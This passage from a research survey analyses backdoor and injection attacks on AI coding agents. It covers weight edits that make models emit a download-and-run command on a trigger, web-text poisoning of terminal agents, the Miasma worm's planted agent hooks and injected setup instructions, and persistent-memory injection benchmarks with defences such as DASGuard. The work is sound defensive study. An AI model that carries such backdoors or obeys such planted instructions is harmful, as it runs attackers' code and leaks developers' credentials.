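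Most of these traces had at most two calls to the model. The researchers repeated the work with up to eight calls, which is still short for a coding session, and Nemotron stayed between 98.6% and 100% throughout. They write that the other two models, with the ordinary-word trigger, may need more data or longer fitting to do better at that length.

### Live runs

The paper includes only one test in which an edited model wrote freely, and it covers only Nemotron. Each run started from a recorded context, and the model received real output from its tools and could give at most two responses. The payload appeared in 98.9% of runs with the added phrase and 98.7% of runs with the ordinary word, so the scores on recorded traces predicted this model's behavior well.

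The free runs also produced the first false triggers. When the trigger was the added phrase, the payload appeared in none of the 2,104 untriggered runs. When the trigger was the ordinary word, the payload appeared in 0.14% of 2,169 untriggered runs, or about three. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but at that rate a company that runs the agent often would see stray payloads. The claim that no leakage occurred holds only for the recorded traces.

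Even this test measured whether the payload appeared in the model's text, not whether it ran. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that tests in which triggered models act freely would help show whether the results extend to complete attacks.

Papailiopoulos demonstrated a complete attack. According to TechRadar, editing ten neurons in Nemotron was enough to implant a payload that downloads and runs a script. The agent was repairing a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a failed-connection error, which was the trigger, and the model's next command downloaded and ran the attacker's script. The demonstration was a single staged run and gives no success rate.

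### Writing the command in the right form

The main tests left out the tool-call format, so Zeng and colleagues tested it separately, using Qwen and a payload that deletes a decoy folder. They fitted a single edit to examples in 15 action formats, and it took 60 neurons instead of six.

| Harness | Format in the fitting data? | Complete, correct action |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 74.8% |
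| SWE-agent | No | 40.0% |
| Terminus 2 | Yes | 26.2% |

Success on a format absent from the fitting data shows that the edit can use the model's existing knowledge of how to write tool calls. The 40% is 22 of 55 traces, again scored on recorded contexts. The edit did worse on Terminus 2, although the fitting data included that format, probably because the format is more complex. Terminus 2 expects a structured object with several fields, while SWE-agent accepts a plain block of shell code. In 88 of the 96 failures on Terminus 2, every token of the command was correct and the errors were in the punctuation or fields around it. Each format had only 36 or 37 triggered examples, so more data might fix many of these errors. No payload appeared in untriggered traces in any of the three harnesses.

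An attacker who knows which harness the victim uses could avoid much of this difficulty by targeting one format, as the ten-neuron demonstration did. An attacker who publishes a model for anyone to download would have to choose between a larger edit and a less reliable backdoor.

### Ordinary ability after the edit

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the edit damages a model by running Qwen without any trigger on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems or tasks that Qwen got right.

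| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
| Edited, phrase trigger | 57.5 | 65.4 | 42.0 |
| Edited, ordinary-word trigger | 60.4 | 65.8 | 42.0 |

On Terminal-Bench, each version had one attempt at each of 88 tasks. The original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37, a gap that chance could easily produce. But no score in the table rose after the edit, and the edited versions solved one or two fewer of the 30 problems in each AIME set when given eight attempts at each problem, so a small real drop in performance is plausible.

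ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes the company's blog post as saying that the model "passes all evaluations". That claim is broader than the evidence, which is one model's benchmark scores on mathematics and terminal work. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro that the framing "gets ahead of the evidence". His criticism is fair with regard to complete attacks, but the paper has stronger evidence for its narrower finding that rewriting a few neurons can make a model write a fixed command on cue while barely changing its ordinary predictions.

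### An idea from a coding agent

Researchers had planted backdoors by editing weights before. Zeng and colleagues cite BadEdit, which did this to language models in 2024, but they credit an AI with the idea of editing dormant neurons one by one and chaining them to produce a command of several tokens. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, came up with the idea in February 2026 and wrote an early version of the attack. According to TechRadar, Papailiopoulos had asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it, and it identified the dormant neurons and refined the method over several experiments. The paper calls the discovery autonomous, although Papailiopoulos had supplied the question.

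Microsoft made the work public in November, about nine months later. Help Net Security reported the announcement on 11 November, and the paper came out the next day. Microsoft said it had seen no attacker use the technique, and published advice on checking weights and limiting agents' permissions along with the work. The paper also includes a detector for such edits. Zeng and colleagues argue that safety research should routinely include AI-led searches for vulnerabilities, and that researchers should analyse serious findings confidentially, work on defences and coordinate disclosure before publishing.

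Secrecy could have bought only limited time. Claude Code is a commercial product, and another customer could have asked it the same question.

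## Poisoned web text and an ordinary file path as the trigger

Lazarus requires a copy of a model's weights, and Kerkoporta requires control of its fine-tuning. An outsider usually has neither. But anyone can publish a web page, and developers pretrain their models on text collected from the web. Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker whose only access was publishing web pages could make a terminal agent issue a command the attacker had chosen. In their experiments, the rest of the pretraining text is clean, and so are the data in all three later stages of training.

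### What earlier experiments left open

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data, and clean safety training afterwards often failed to remove them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that the attacker in that experiment acts after pretraining and before safety training, when an outsider is unlikely to have access. The payload in *Sleeper Agents* was also only text, not a command.

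Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison, and then trained them on clean data to act as chatbots. Three of the attacks used a trigger, which made the model write gibberish in one, repeat its prompt in another, and comply with harmful requests in the third. A fourth had no trigger and biased the model's answers towards a chosen product or a false claim. All except the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after the clean training. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison.

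Even a tiny percentage of a large model's training text is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage. They pretrained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text, and tried to teach them to write gibberish in response to a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents failed at every model size, but 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, 50 to 90 poisoned examples likewise made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German in response to a trigger in more than 80% of tests, whether the full training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

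Gibberish is an easier payload than a command, though, because any nonsense counts as a success, while a command has to contain the right address and be runnable. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish straight after pretraining, with no later training stages, and left agents to future work. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, wrote in its account of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

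In a side experiment, clean training did weaken a backdoor. The payload was a switch from English to German, and the corrective examples were German questions with English answers. About 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in one model, and a larger set cut it almost to zero in another. These examples directly contradict the payload, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor has no reason to write such examples for a hidden command.

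### From web text to a terminal agent

Hu and colleagues pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model for one pass over 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, with poisoned documents inserted at random positions. The main poison rate was 0.1% of all tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents.

The researchers then turned each model into a terminal agent. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about commands and code. Preference training used pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving 200 small command-line tasks. For the largest model, pretraining took four and a half days, supervised fine-tuning about eight hours, reinforcement learning nine hours and preference training 25 minutes. The stages after pretraining involved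 much less clean training than a commercial developer would carry out, so they are a weaker test of whether a backdoor survives.

A test counted as a success if the model's response contained a command that fetches a script from the attacker's address and runs it at once. The researchers had another language model assess a sample of these commands instead of running them. It judged that 98.5% of the commands from the path trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string would work.

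### Showing the behaviour and stating the rule

Hu and colleagues compared two designs for poisoned documents, assuming an attacker who can only publish them. A demonstration is a made-up conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Zhang and colleagues had used this kind of poison. A declaration is an ordinary technical document, such as a forum answer, manual page or commit message, that mentions as fact that the trigger calls for the attacker's command.

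Demonstrations look like the better choice, because they resemble what the agent will later do. They failed almost completely. After all the training stages, the 4-billion-weight model poisoned with demonstrations produced the payload on 3.2% of prompts with the path trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. With declarations, the figures were 92.7% and 10.5%. (All four are Pass@32 figures, which count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload.)

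This is partly because the attacker doesn't know which symbols the developer will use to mark the turns of a conversation. The researchers wrote their demonstrations in 32 public formats and deliberately left out the one the finished agents used. A model can learn from these demonstrations that the payload follows the trigger in those formats, and clean fine-tuning then teaches it different behaviour in a new format. A declaration isn't tied to any format, so the model can recall the stated rule in whichever one it ends up using. The clean training data also doesn't contradict the rule.

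Hu and colleagues describe the difference as one between a response pattern and a belief. Other work supports the general idea. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discuss a model's tendency to cheat on tasks can raise or lower how often it cheats. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, gives a model what they count as a genuine belief.

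A simpler explanation also fits the terminal results. In these tests, the agent turns a request into a command, and models learn which command suits which situation from software documentation. The declarations look like documentation, so the model may retrieve the attacker's command as it would any other documented one. The comparison was also slightly uneven, with declarations in 50 writing styles and demonstrations in 20. This difference could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

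### A rare string and a company's name

Both designs came in two versions, one triggered by a rare string and the other by an ordinary one. The rare string was a run of unusual punctuation marks. In the tests, it arrived in a short passage, such as an excerpt from a chat or a log, attached to an unrelated command-line task, much as a prompt injection would. The ordinary string was any file path that contained the name of a particular AI company. The company's staff have folders with its name and type those paths into requests.

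The table gives results for the declarations at the 0.1% poison rate, averaged over three training runs. The four middle columns show Pass@32, and the last column shows the percentage of single attempts that produced the payload.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
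| Path, 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Path, 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Path, 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

In most rows, the clean fine-tuning made the backdoor much more active. A freshly pretrained model continues text but doesn't answer requests in the agent's format, so it rarely replies with a command. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to write commands, and it then writes the attacker's as well as legitimate ones. The exception was one of the three 4-billion-weight runs with the path trigger, which had already reached 85% before fine-tuning. The two later stages changed little, as in the reinforcement-learning tests by Boisvert and colleagues and by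 Syros and colleagues.

Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. On a test of command writing, the finished poisoned models chose the right program 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. Both kinds of model wrote exactly the expected command in only about 12% of cases, so they were weak agents by current standards.

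### One attempt or thirty-two

If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of producing the payload, then

$$\text{Pass@32} = 1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

The chance that one triggered request goes wrong is 50.9%, not 92.7%, and it ranged from 37% to 62% across the three training runs. For the rare string it is 1.8%. A 2% chance per attempt gives about a 48% chance of at least one success over repeated attempts, so a backdoor that rarely fires can look like one that fires half the time.

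The attack's success rate varied by prompt. With the rare string, the payload appeared in 1.8% of attempts. If that rate had been the same for every prompt, Pass@32 would have been about 44%, but it was 10.5%. The payload never appeared in 32 attempts on roughly nine prompts in ten, and it appeared in about one attempt in six on the others. With the path trigger, it appeared in more than half of all attempts but never on about 7% of the prompts.

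Repeating one request 32 times gives the attacker different odds from meeting the trigger in 32 different tasks. If a model's backdoor fires 1.8% of the time on average, it has about a 44% chance of firing at least once over 32 randomly chosen tasks, because some of them would probably be susceptible. Pass@32 therefore understates the risk from an attacker who waits for many victims, but greatly overstates the risk for a single request.

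Even so, the rare string is far weaker here than in Kerkoporta, where the attacker controlled the fine-tuning and could teach the model the exact sequence of steps.

### What the model responds to

The path trigger also worked with paths that were not in the poison. The test requests contained 982 such paths, and after supervised fine-tuning the 4-billion-weight models produced the payload on 92.0% of these requests, compared with 92.2% for paths taken from the poison. The models had learned something these paths have in common, most obviously the name in them.

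Hu and colleagues ran two kinds of control. They trained one unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages, and none ever produced the payload, with or without the trigger, so the attacker's address came from the poison. They also gave the poisoned models requests without a trigger. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the models never produced the payload after the later stages of training. On the rare-string tasks, with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The headline results use a different measure, the share of prompts, and by that measure the worst case was 1.0%. The 10.5% figure is therefore comparable with 1.0%, not 0.06%.

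The reported controls for the strongest result do not include setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the request. The requests that contained a company path were all about setting something up. In the paper's printed example, the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script, and fetching and running a script is a natural response. The rare-string tasks covered files, logs and disks, and the researchers removed any that involved downloading or installing because such tasks might set off the payload by themselves. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% therefore probably comes from the tasks rather than the triggers.

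An attacker might not mind if the backdoor also fired on other people's setup requests, since that would bring more victims, but it would make the backdoor easier to notice. The false-trigger rate on these requests, where false triggers are most likely, has not been measured.

The path also always came in the user's own request, whereas in real work an agent meets far more paths in folder listings, error messages and logs. Yang and colleagues found that it was harder to train their shopping agent to respond to a trigger in returned material than to one in the request. The path experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain if the path appeared in returned material. In each test, the model gave one short reply to one request, without a coding harness.

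### Smaller amounts of poison

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 92% at a poison rate of 0.1% and say that the success rate stays positive at 0.0005%. The first result is for the company path and the second is for the rare string. With the rare string, the success rate was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% in the single run used for this comparison, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. The researchers attribute the slight rise at the lowest poison rate to chance, since they trained only one model at each rate.

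The 1.4% is 14 prompts in 1,000, and the rate per attempt is only 0.07%, so the backdoor is very weak. The result is still evidence of a backdoor, because no unpoisoned model ever produced the address in the payload, and this model never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger.

The researchers also tried other combinations, with one run each. They gave these smaller models fewer tokens of clean text (15 billion for the 0.6-billion-weight model and 40 billion for the 1.7-billion-weight model), as a developer on a budget would. The table shows Pass@32 after all stages, with a dash where they report no run.

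| Poisoned documents | Rare string, 0.6 billion | Rare string, 1.7 billion | Rare string, 4 billion | Path, 0.6 billion | Path, 1.7 billion | Path, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | – | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 | – | – | – |

No model learned the command from 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Their documents averaged about 1,700 tokens and these about 200, so a fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, which contain about as much text as their 250. At that amount the command backdoor was absent or barely present in all four runs, so the finding that a little poisoned text is enough does not carry over from gibberish to commands, at least in models of this size.

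The company path was by far the stronger trigger at the main dose of 0.1%, or 500,000 poisoned documents, but it never worked in the finished models at any lower dose tested. The largest of those was 2,500 documents. The path trigger therefore starts to work somewhere between 2,500 and 500,000 documents, and producing enough of them could take an attacker anything from a weekend's effort to a large campaign.

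### Are larger models easier to poison?

Hu and colleagues report that attack success rises with model size in every configuration, and they expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable. The averages for the finished agents support the reported trend. With the path trigger, Pass@32 rises from 13% to 52% to 93% as model size increases, and single-attempt rates rise even more steeply.

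Individual runs follow model size less closely. With the path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84%, and the highest came close to the lowest 4-billion-parameter model, at 88%. With the rare string, the highest 1.7-billion-parameter result (9.4%) exceeded the lowest 4-billion-parameter one (3.8%). Three runs at each of three sizes are enough to show a trend, but not exactly how the rate changes with size.

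The runs with fewer poisoned documents don't follow this pattern. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8% and the 4-billion-weight model 0.8%. The larger model trained on more clean text, so poison made up a smaller share of its data, which may explain some of the gap. If so, the number of poisoned documents isn't the only thing that matters for this kind of payload. Chance must also play a large part, because no 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8% with the rare string and ten times as many poisoned documents.

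Other studies disagree about size, partly because they measure different things:

- Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning were more likely to persist in larger models.
- Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more prone to repeating their prompts on cue, but saw no clear pattern in their other attacks.
- Souly and colleagues found that size made no difference to the number of documents needed. Since larger models train on more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant poison, they argue that attacks become easier with scale.
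- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a bias without a trigger. Supervised fine-tuning left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million weights and under 15% in models with 0.7 and 1.3 billion.

The last result comes from models mostly smaller than Hu's smallest, and it involves a general preference for one car maker rather than a command tied to a cue. It does show that later training can remove more poison from a larger model. The safest reading is that size gave no protection in the range that Hu and colleagues tried. Their forecast for commercial models extends a trend across three small sizes to models that are orders of magnitude larger. Those models also go through longer clean training and extra stages that give more weight to better data, and Hu and colleagues say they didn't test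 such a stage.

### Could an outsider plant that much text?

The experiments begin with the poisoned text already in the collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, describes two ways of getting it there. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later users download. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of two large datasets this way. Wikipedia's snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later.

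Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia was 4.3% of the data that Zhang and colleagues used, so an attacker could control up to about 0.27% of that data, more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues needed. But Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection. The same attack would reach about 0.004% of those documents, so the growth of web collections has made this route much less useful.

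Graf and colleagues looked at public comment sections instead, which an attacker could fill with automated posts. They estimated the chance that a comment placed on a randomly chosen web page ends up in the training data:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013.$$

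At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The 500,000 documents in Hu's main experiment would take nearly 400 million. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 13 million, but many sites would block a campaign of that size.

The estimate has several weaknesses. For ethical reasons, the researchers swapped poison into saved copies of pages instead of posting it on live sites. They counted pages that show comments, so they may have included many that would reject automated posts. They also modelled only one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Their comments averaged under 40 words and appeared in pages about other topics, whereas Hu's poison consisted of whole documents about the rule. No experiment has tested whether a model would learn a command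 from a rule stated in stray comments.

It is also unclear whether poisoning a larger collection takes the same share of its tokens or only the same number of documents. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, the main dose of 0.1% would be nearly 6 billion tokens. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker needs only the same 100 million tokens as before. Hu and colleagues held the collection at 100 billion tokens for all their runs at the 0.1% rate, so those runs can't show which is true, and their few runs on smaller collections are too noisy to settle the question.

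### Why filtering the text is hard

Developers already filter web text heavily, but mostly for quality. Graf and colleagues estimated that the filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments and about 93% of the same pages with their original comments, so the poison made almost no difference. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a malicious comment is more likely to get through if it appears under a well-written article.

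A filter could easily catch poisoned demonstrations, because conversation markers are conspicuous in the middle of a web page. Declarations have no such markers, and a page that tells readers to download and run a script looks like thousands of legitimate installation guides. A developer who removed every such page would lose material that a terminal agent needs for its ordinary work. The company path would not stand out to a filter either, because it is an ordinary string.

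Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removes unnatural poison, such as text meant to trigger gibberish, but preserves about two thirds of planted claims. Rewriting would therefore probably damage a rare-string trigger more than a company name in plain prose. The backdoor would still be useless unless the attacker's exact address also survived the rewriting.

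Screening has done badly even on far smaller collections. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several detectors, including a language model that judged each example, on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were meant to leak data through fine-tuning and, like many declarations, contained nothing overtly harmful. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues taught models secret responses that never appear in the training text, with under 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. Their method computes the poison from a model's gradients, the signals used in training, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model would have to use a substitute.

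Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need to catch almost every poisoned document, but their results suggest a lower standard for terminal agents. A filter that caught 90% of the poison would reduce a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.01%. In their single run at 0.01%, the rare-string backdoor's success rate was 0.8%, down from 20.0% at 0.1%. The stricter standard is right for backdoors that produce gibberish, because a few hundred documents are enough to plant them. Against backdoors that produce commands, a mediocre filter might defeat most of the attack, though nobody has measured this for the company path at intermediate amounts of poison.

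All the poison in these experiments promotes one address, which the attacker has to repeat across the documents so that the model memorizes it. A developer could therefore count the addresses that appear in download-and-run commands and look into any that are common in the collection but belong to no known software. An attacker who used many addresses would probably need more poison for each. Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its filtering and did not test a filter themselves, so this defence is plausible but their experiments don't show whether it works.

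Other proposals depend less on content. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that appeared suddenly. These measures would hinder the comment campaign but do little against an attacker who publishes the documents on their own website. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. Developers have this advantage only if they keep their training text and search it again when they learn what to look for. Hu and colleagues put more weight on checking an agent's commands before they run.

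## Hidden payloads in repositories and workspaces, with an uncorrupted model

An attacker can plant a hostile file in a project that developers already trust, and the attack can work even if the model is uncorrupted. Unlike poisoned web text, the file doesn't have to get through a model developer's filters and several rounds of training before it can produce a command. An attacker used this method against Microsoft in June 2026.

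### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm that steals developers' access keys and uses them to publish copies of itself in the victims' own software projects. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that a criminal group called TeamPCP released publicly in mid-May. On 5 June it reached Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. (A repository is a project's folder of files together with the history of changes to them.)

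*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026), a first-hand analysis for the security company StepSecurity, traces the attack to a single change in durabletask, a Microsoft toolkit for building cloud applications. The attacker made the change through a contributor's account, backdated it to 2020 and marked it to skip the project's automatic checks. The attacker described it as an edit to the source code, but it only added five files. One was the payload, a 4.6-megabyte script scrambled to make it hard to read. The other four were settings files that each made a different tool start the script.

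| Tool | What the planted file did | What started the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Added a hook, a command that runs at a set moment, to the start of every session | The harness |
| Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent | Added the same kind of hook | The harness |
| Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent | Told the agent that project setup required running the script | The model, if it obeyed |
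| VS Code, a code editor | Added a task that runs when someone opens the folder | The editor |

Three of Miasma's four routes used ordinary automation features. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the script ran when the session began, without any request from the model, and in VS Code no model was involved. Only the Cursor file was a prompt injection, and Kurmi gives no figure for how often the agent followed it. News reports described Miasma as an attack on AI coding tools, which is fair only as a description of the victims' software.

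According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the parent worm had already added Claude Code hooks and VS Code tasks to infected machines in May so that it would keep running after the victim uninstalled the package that delivered it. One of the Kerkoporta payloads also installs a persistent hook, so a model with a backdoor in its weights could leave a machine in much the same state.

Pires, Zi and colleagues found in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* that the script collected credentials for GitHub and for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, encrypted them and uploaded them to GitHub repositories that it created. If the access token that the worm had created stopped working, as it would if the victim revoked it, a command deleted the victim's home folder. Pires and colleagues advise stopping the worm's processes before replacing credentials.

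### How many repositories, and what harm

Hours after the malicious change, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four of Microsoft's GitHub organizations within 105 seconds. Several outlets, including Expert Insights in *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), treat all 73 as compromised by the worm, but Kurmi documents the planted files in only one. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which published an early list of the disabled repositories, called their link to the worm circumstantial at that stage.

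The two analyses also disagree about how GitHub chose the 73. Kurmi checked 16 similar Microsoft repositories, found them all still available and concluded that the selection was precise. OpenSourceMalware pointed to unrelated projects on the list, such as the documentation for Windows drivers, and concluded that GitHub had selected by ownership. Neither argument shows how many repositories held hostile files, and Microsoft's statements mention only "potential malicious content".

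The best-documented harm came from the shutdown itself. One disabled repository held a component that other companies' automated pipelines fetch whenever they deploy software to Microsoft's cloud, and those pipelines stopped working. More than 20 developers reported failures on a Microsoft forum. A Microsoft employee suggested a policy violation, then twelve minutes later called the problem an "internal management issue".

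There is less evidence of theft. The Hacker News counted 95 public repositories holding stolen secrets, but that figure covers the whole campaign. Microsoft notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content, and ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* reports that the number of downloads is unknown. None of these accounts identifies a developer who lost credentials through the Microsoft repositories. By 9 June, Microsoft had told Expert Insights that all the repositories were available again after review.

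Microsoft had warnings. Its own researchers had published an analysis of Miasma three days before the attack. On 19 May an attacker had also uploaded three malicious versions of the durabletask package to the public registry for Python software, using the same contributor's credentials. Kurmi sees three possible explanations for the account's second appearance:

- Nobody fully replaced the credentials after May.
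- The contributor opened an infected repository in a coding tool, and the worm stole new ones.
- The attacker used someone else's access and forged the contributor's name on the change.

Later versions also tried to disrupt AI-powered scanners with a prompt injection, placed in a comment in the infected packages' malicious script (The Hacker News, 2026).

### A setup guide that leads to a stranger's script

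Anyone who opened the durabletask files could have seen that something was wrong. In June 2026 Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a group of security researchers, demonstrated an attack that is much harder to spot. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a repository with normal-looking setup instructions and a software package built to fail on first use. The error message recommends an initialization command, which fetches text from a source the attacker controls and runs it.

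A coding agent such as Claude Code follows the instructions, encounters the error and applies the recommended fix. In the demonstration, this opened a connection through which the attacker could control the computer with the developer's privileges. A conscientious person might take the same steps with an unfamiliar project. Help Net Security classes the attack as prompt injection, though its account describes no instruction to depart from the user's request.

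It also says that the repository contains no malicious code. That description is too lenient, because the repository includes a script that runs whatever an outside source returns, and a reviewer who followed the chain that far should be alarmed. The reviewer still cannot find the payload, because it arrives only when the script runs, and the attacker can change it at any time. The short download commands in the Lazarus demonstrations give the attacker the same advantage.

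0DIN recommends that agents show the user both a command and what it will execute. For a script like this one, the harness would have to fetch the text once, display it and run that same copy, since a second request could return something different. The demonstration is a proof of concept, and Help Net Security reports neither a success rate nor any victims.

### Rules that an agent stores and obeys later

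A hostile instruction can also persist after the session in which the agent reads it. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) presents ClawTrojan, a benchmark of such attacks. The benchmark is modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that keeps an agent's memory, notes and project files on the user's computer. The attacker controls outside material that the agent reads, but does not control the user's requests, the standing instructions or the model's weights.

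In one example, a project note says that every release report needs a short diagnostic section, and a settings file added later defines that section as text copied from the user's private notes. Neither file looks alarming alone. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the private notes into a document that other people will read. The planted rule works like a backdoor triggered by an ordinary request, except that it sits in readable files.

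ClawTrojan contains 339 attacks and 23 harmless or borderline cases. A language model judged whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted at each step. The table gives the share of steps that succeeded and the share of attacks in which every malicious step succeeded.

| Agent and defence | Steps | Whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no defence | 95.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-5.1, no defence | 90.1% | 76.7% |
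| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no defence | 88.0% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with CaMeL, the best existing defence tested | 74.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with DASGuard, the new defence | 15.8% | 5.9% |

The GPT-5.4 figure in the paper's abstract partly reflects how Tan and colleagues built the benchmark. They tried each attack on GPT-5.4, repaired it if it didn't produce the expected result, and then ran a quicker check on GLM-5.1. They don't describe using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this process, so its 88.0% is better evidence that the attacks work on other models. Their comparison with two older prompt-injection benchmarks, on which no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, is also weaker because nobody had tuned those older attacks against that model.

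In the figures for whole attacks, each step starts from a prepared copy of the workspace that already contains the earlier contamination. Success on every step therefore doesn't show that one agent, left to run, would have written the bad rule itself and then obeyed it.

DASGuard checks each file edit or external action the agent proposes before it takes effect. It looks for text that works as an instruction and is about to enter a sensitive place, such as the agent's memory or policy files, and traces where that text came from. The user's words can authorize the change, but a web page or a tool's output cannot. DASGuard removes unauthorized instructions from the edit, or blocks the action if it can't be undone. When Tan and colleagues removed the labels that record each text's origin, the attack success rate per step went back up to 92.7%, so most of the protection comes from those labels.

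DASGuard wrongly interfered with about 12 of 92 harmless steps, compared with 1 of 92 for the undefended agent. Tan and colleagues list other limits, including that they used a synthetic workspace and did not test against attackers who know how the defence works. DASGuard would probably not have stopped Miasma's hooks, because it examines operations that the agent proposes, and a harness runs session hooks without the agent proposing them.

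### Triggers in plans, memories and tool results

*BackdoorAgent* also measures how well the attacks it classifies work. Its framework wraps an agent's planning, memory (stored text that it retrieves as it works) and tools, and plants the trigger in the output of one of them. The researchers then run the agent for several steps and check whether it does what the attacker wanted. The paper's conference record, in the Findings of ACL 2026, keeps the same headline figures for agents built on GPT models: 43.58% for planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools.

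These figures are average attack success rates, the share of triggered tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim. The abstract calls them rates of "trigger persistence", but the paper doesn't report how many steps a trigger lasted. The table gives the same averages for each family of models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Models | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44% | 78% | 60% |
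| Claude | 10% | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini | 39% | 75% | 49% |
| Qwen | 35% | 55% | 54% |
| DeepSeek | 28% | 39% | 42% |

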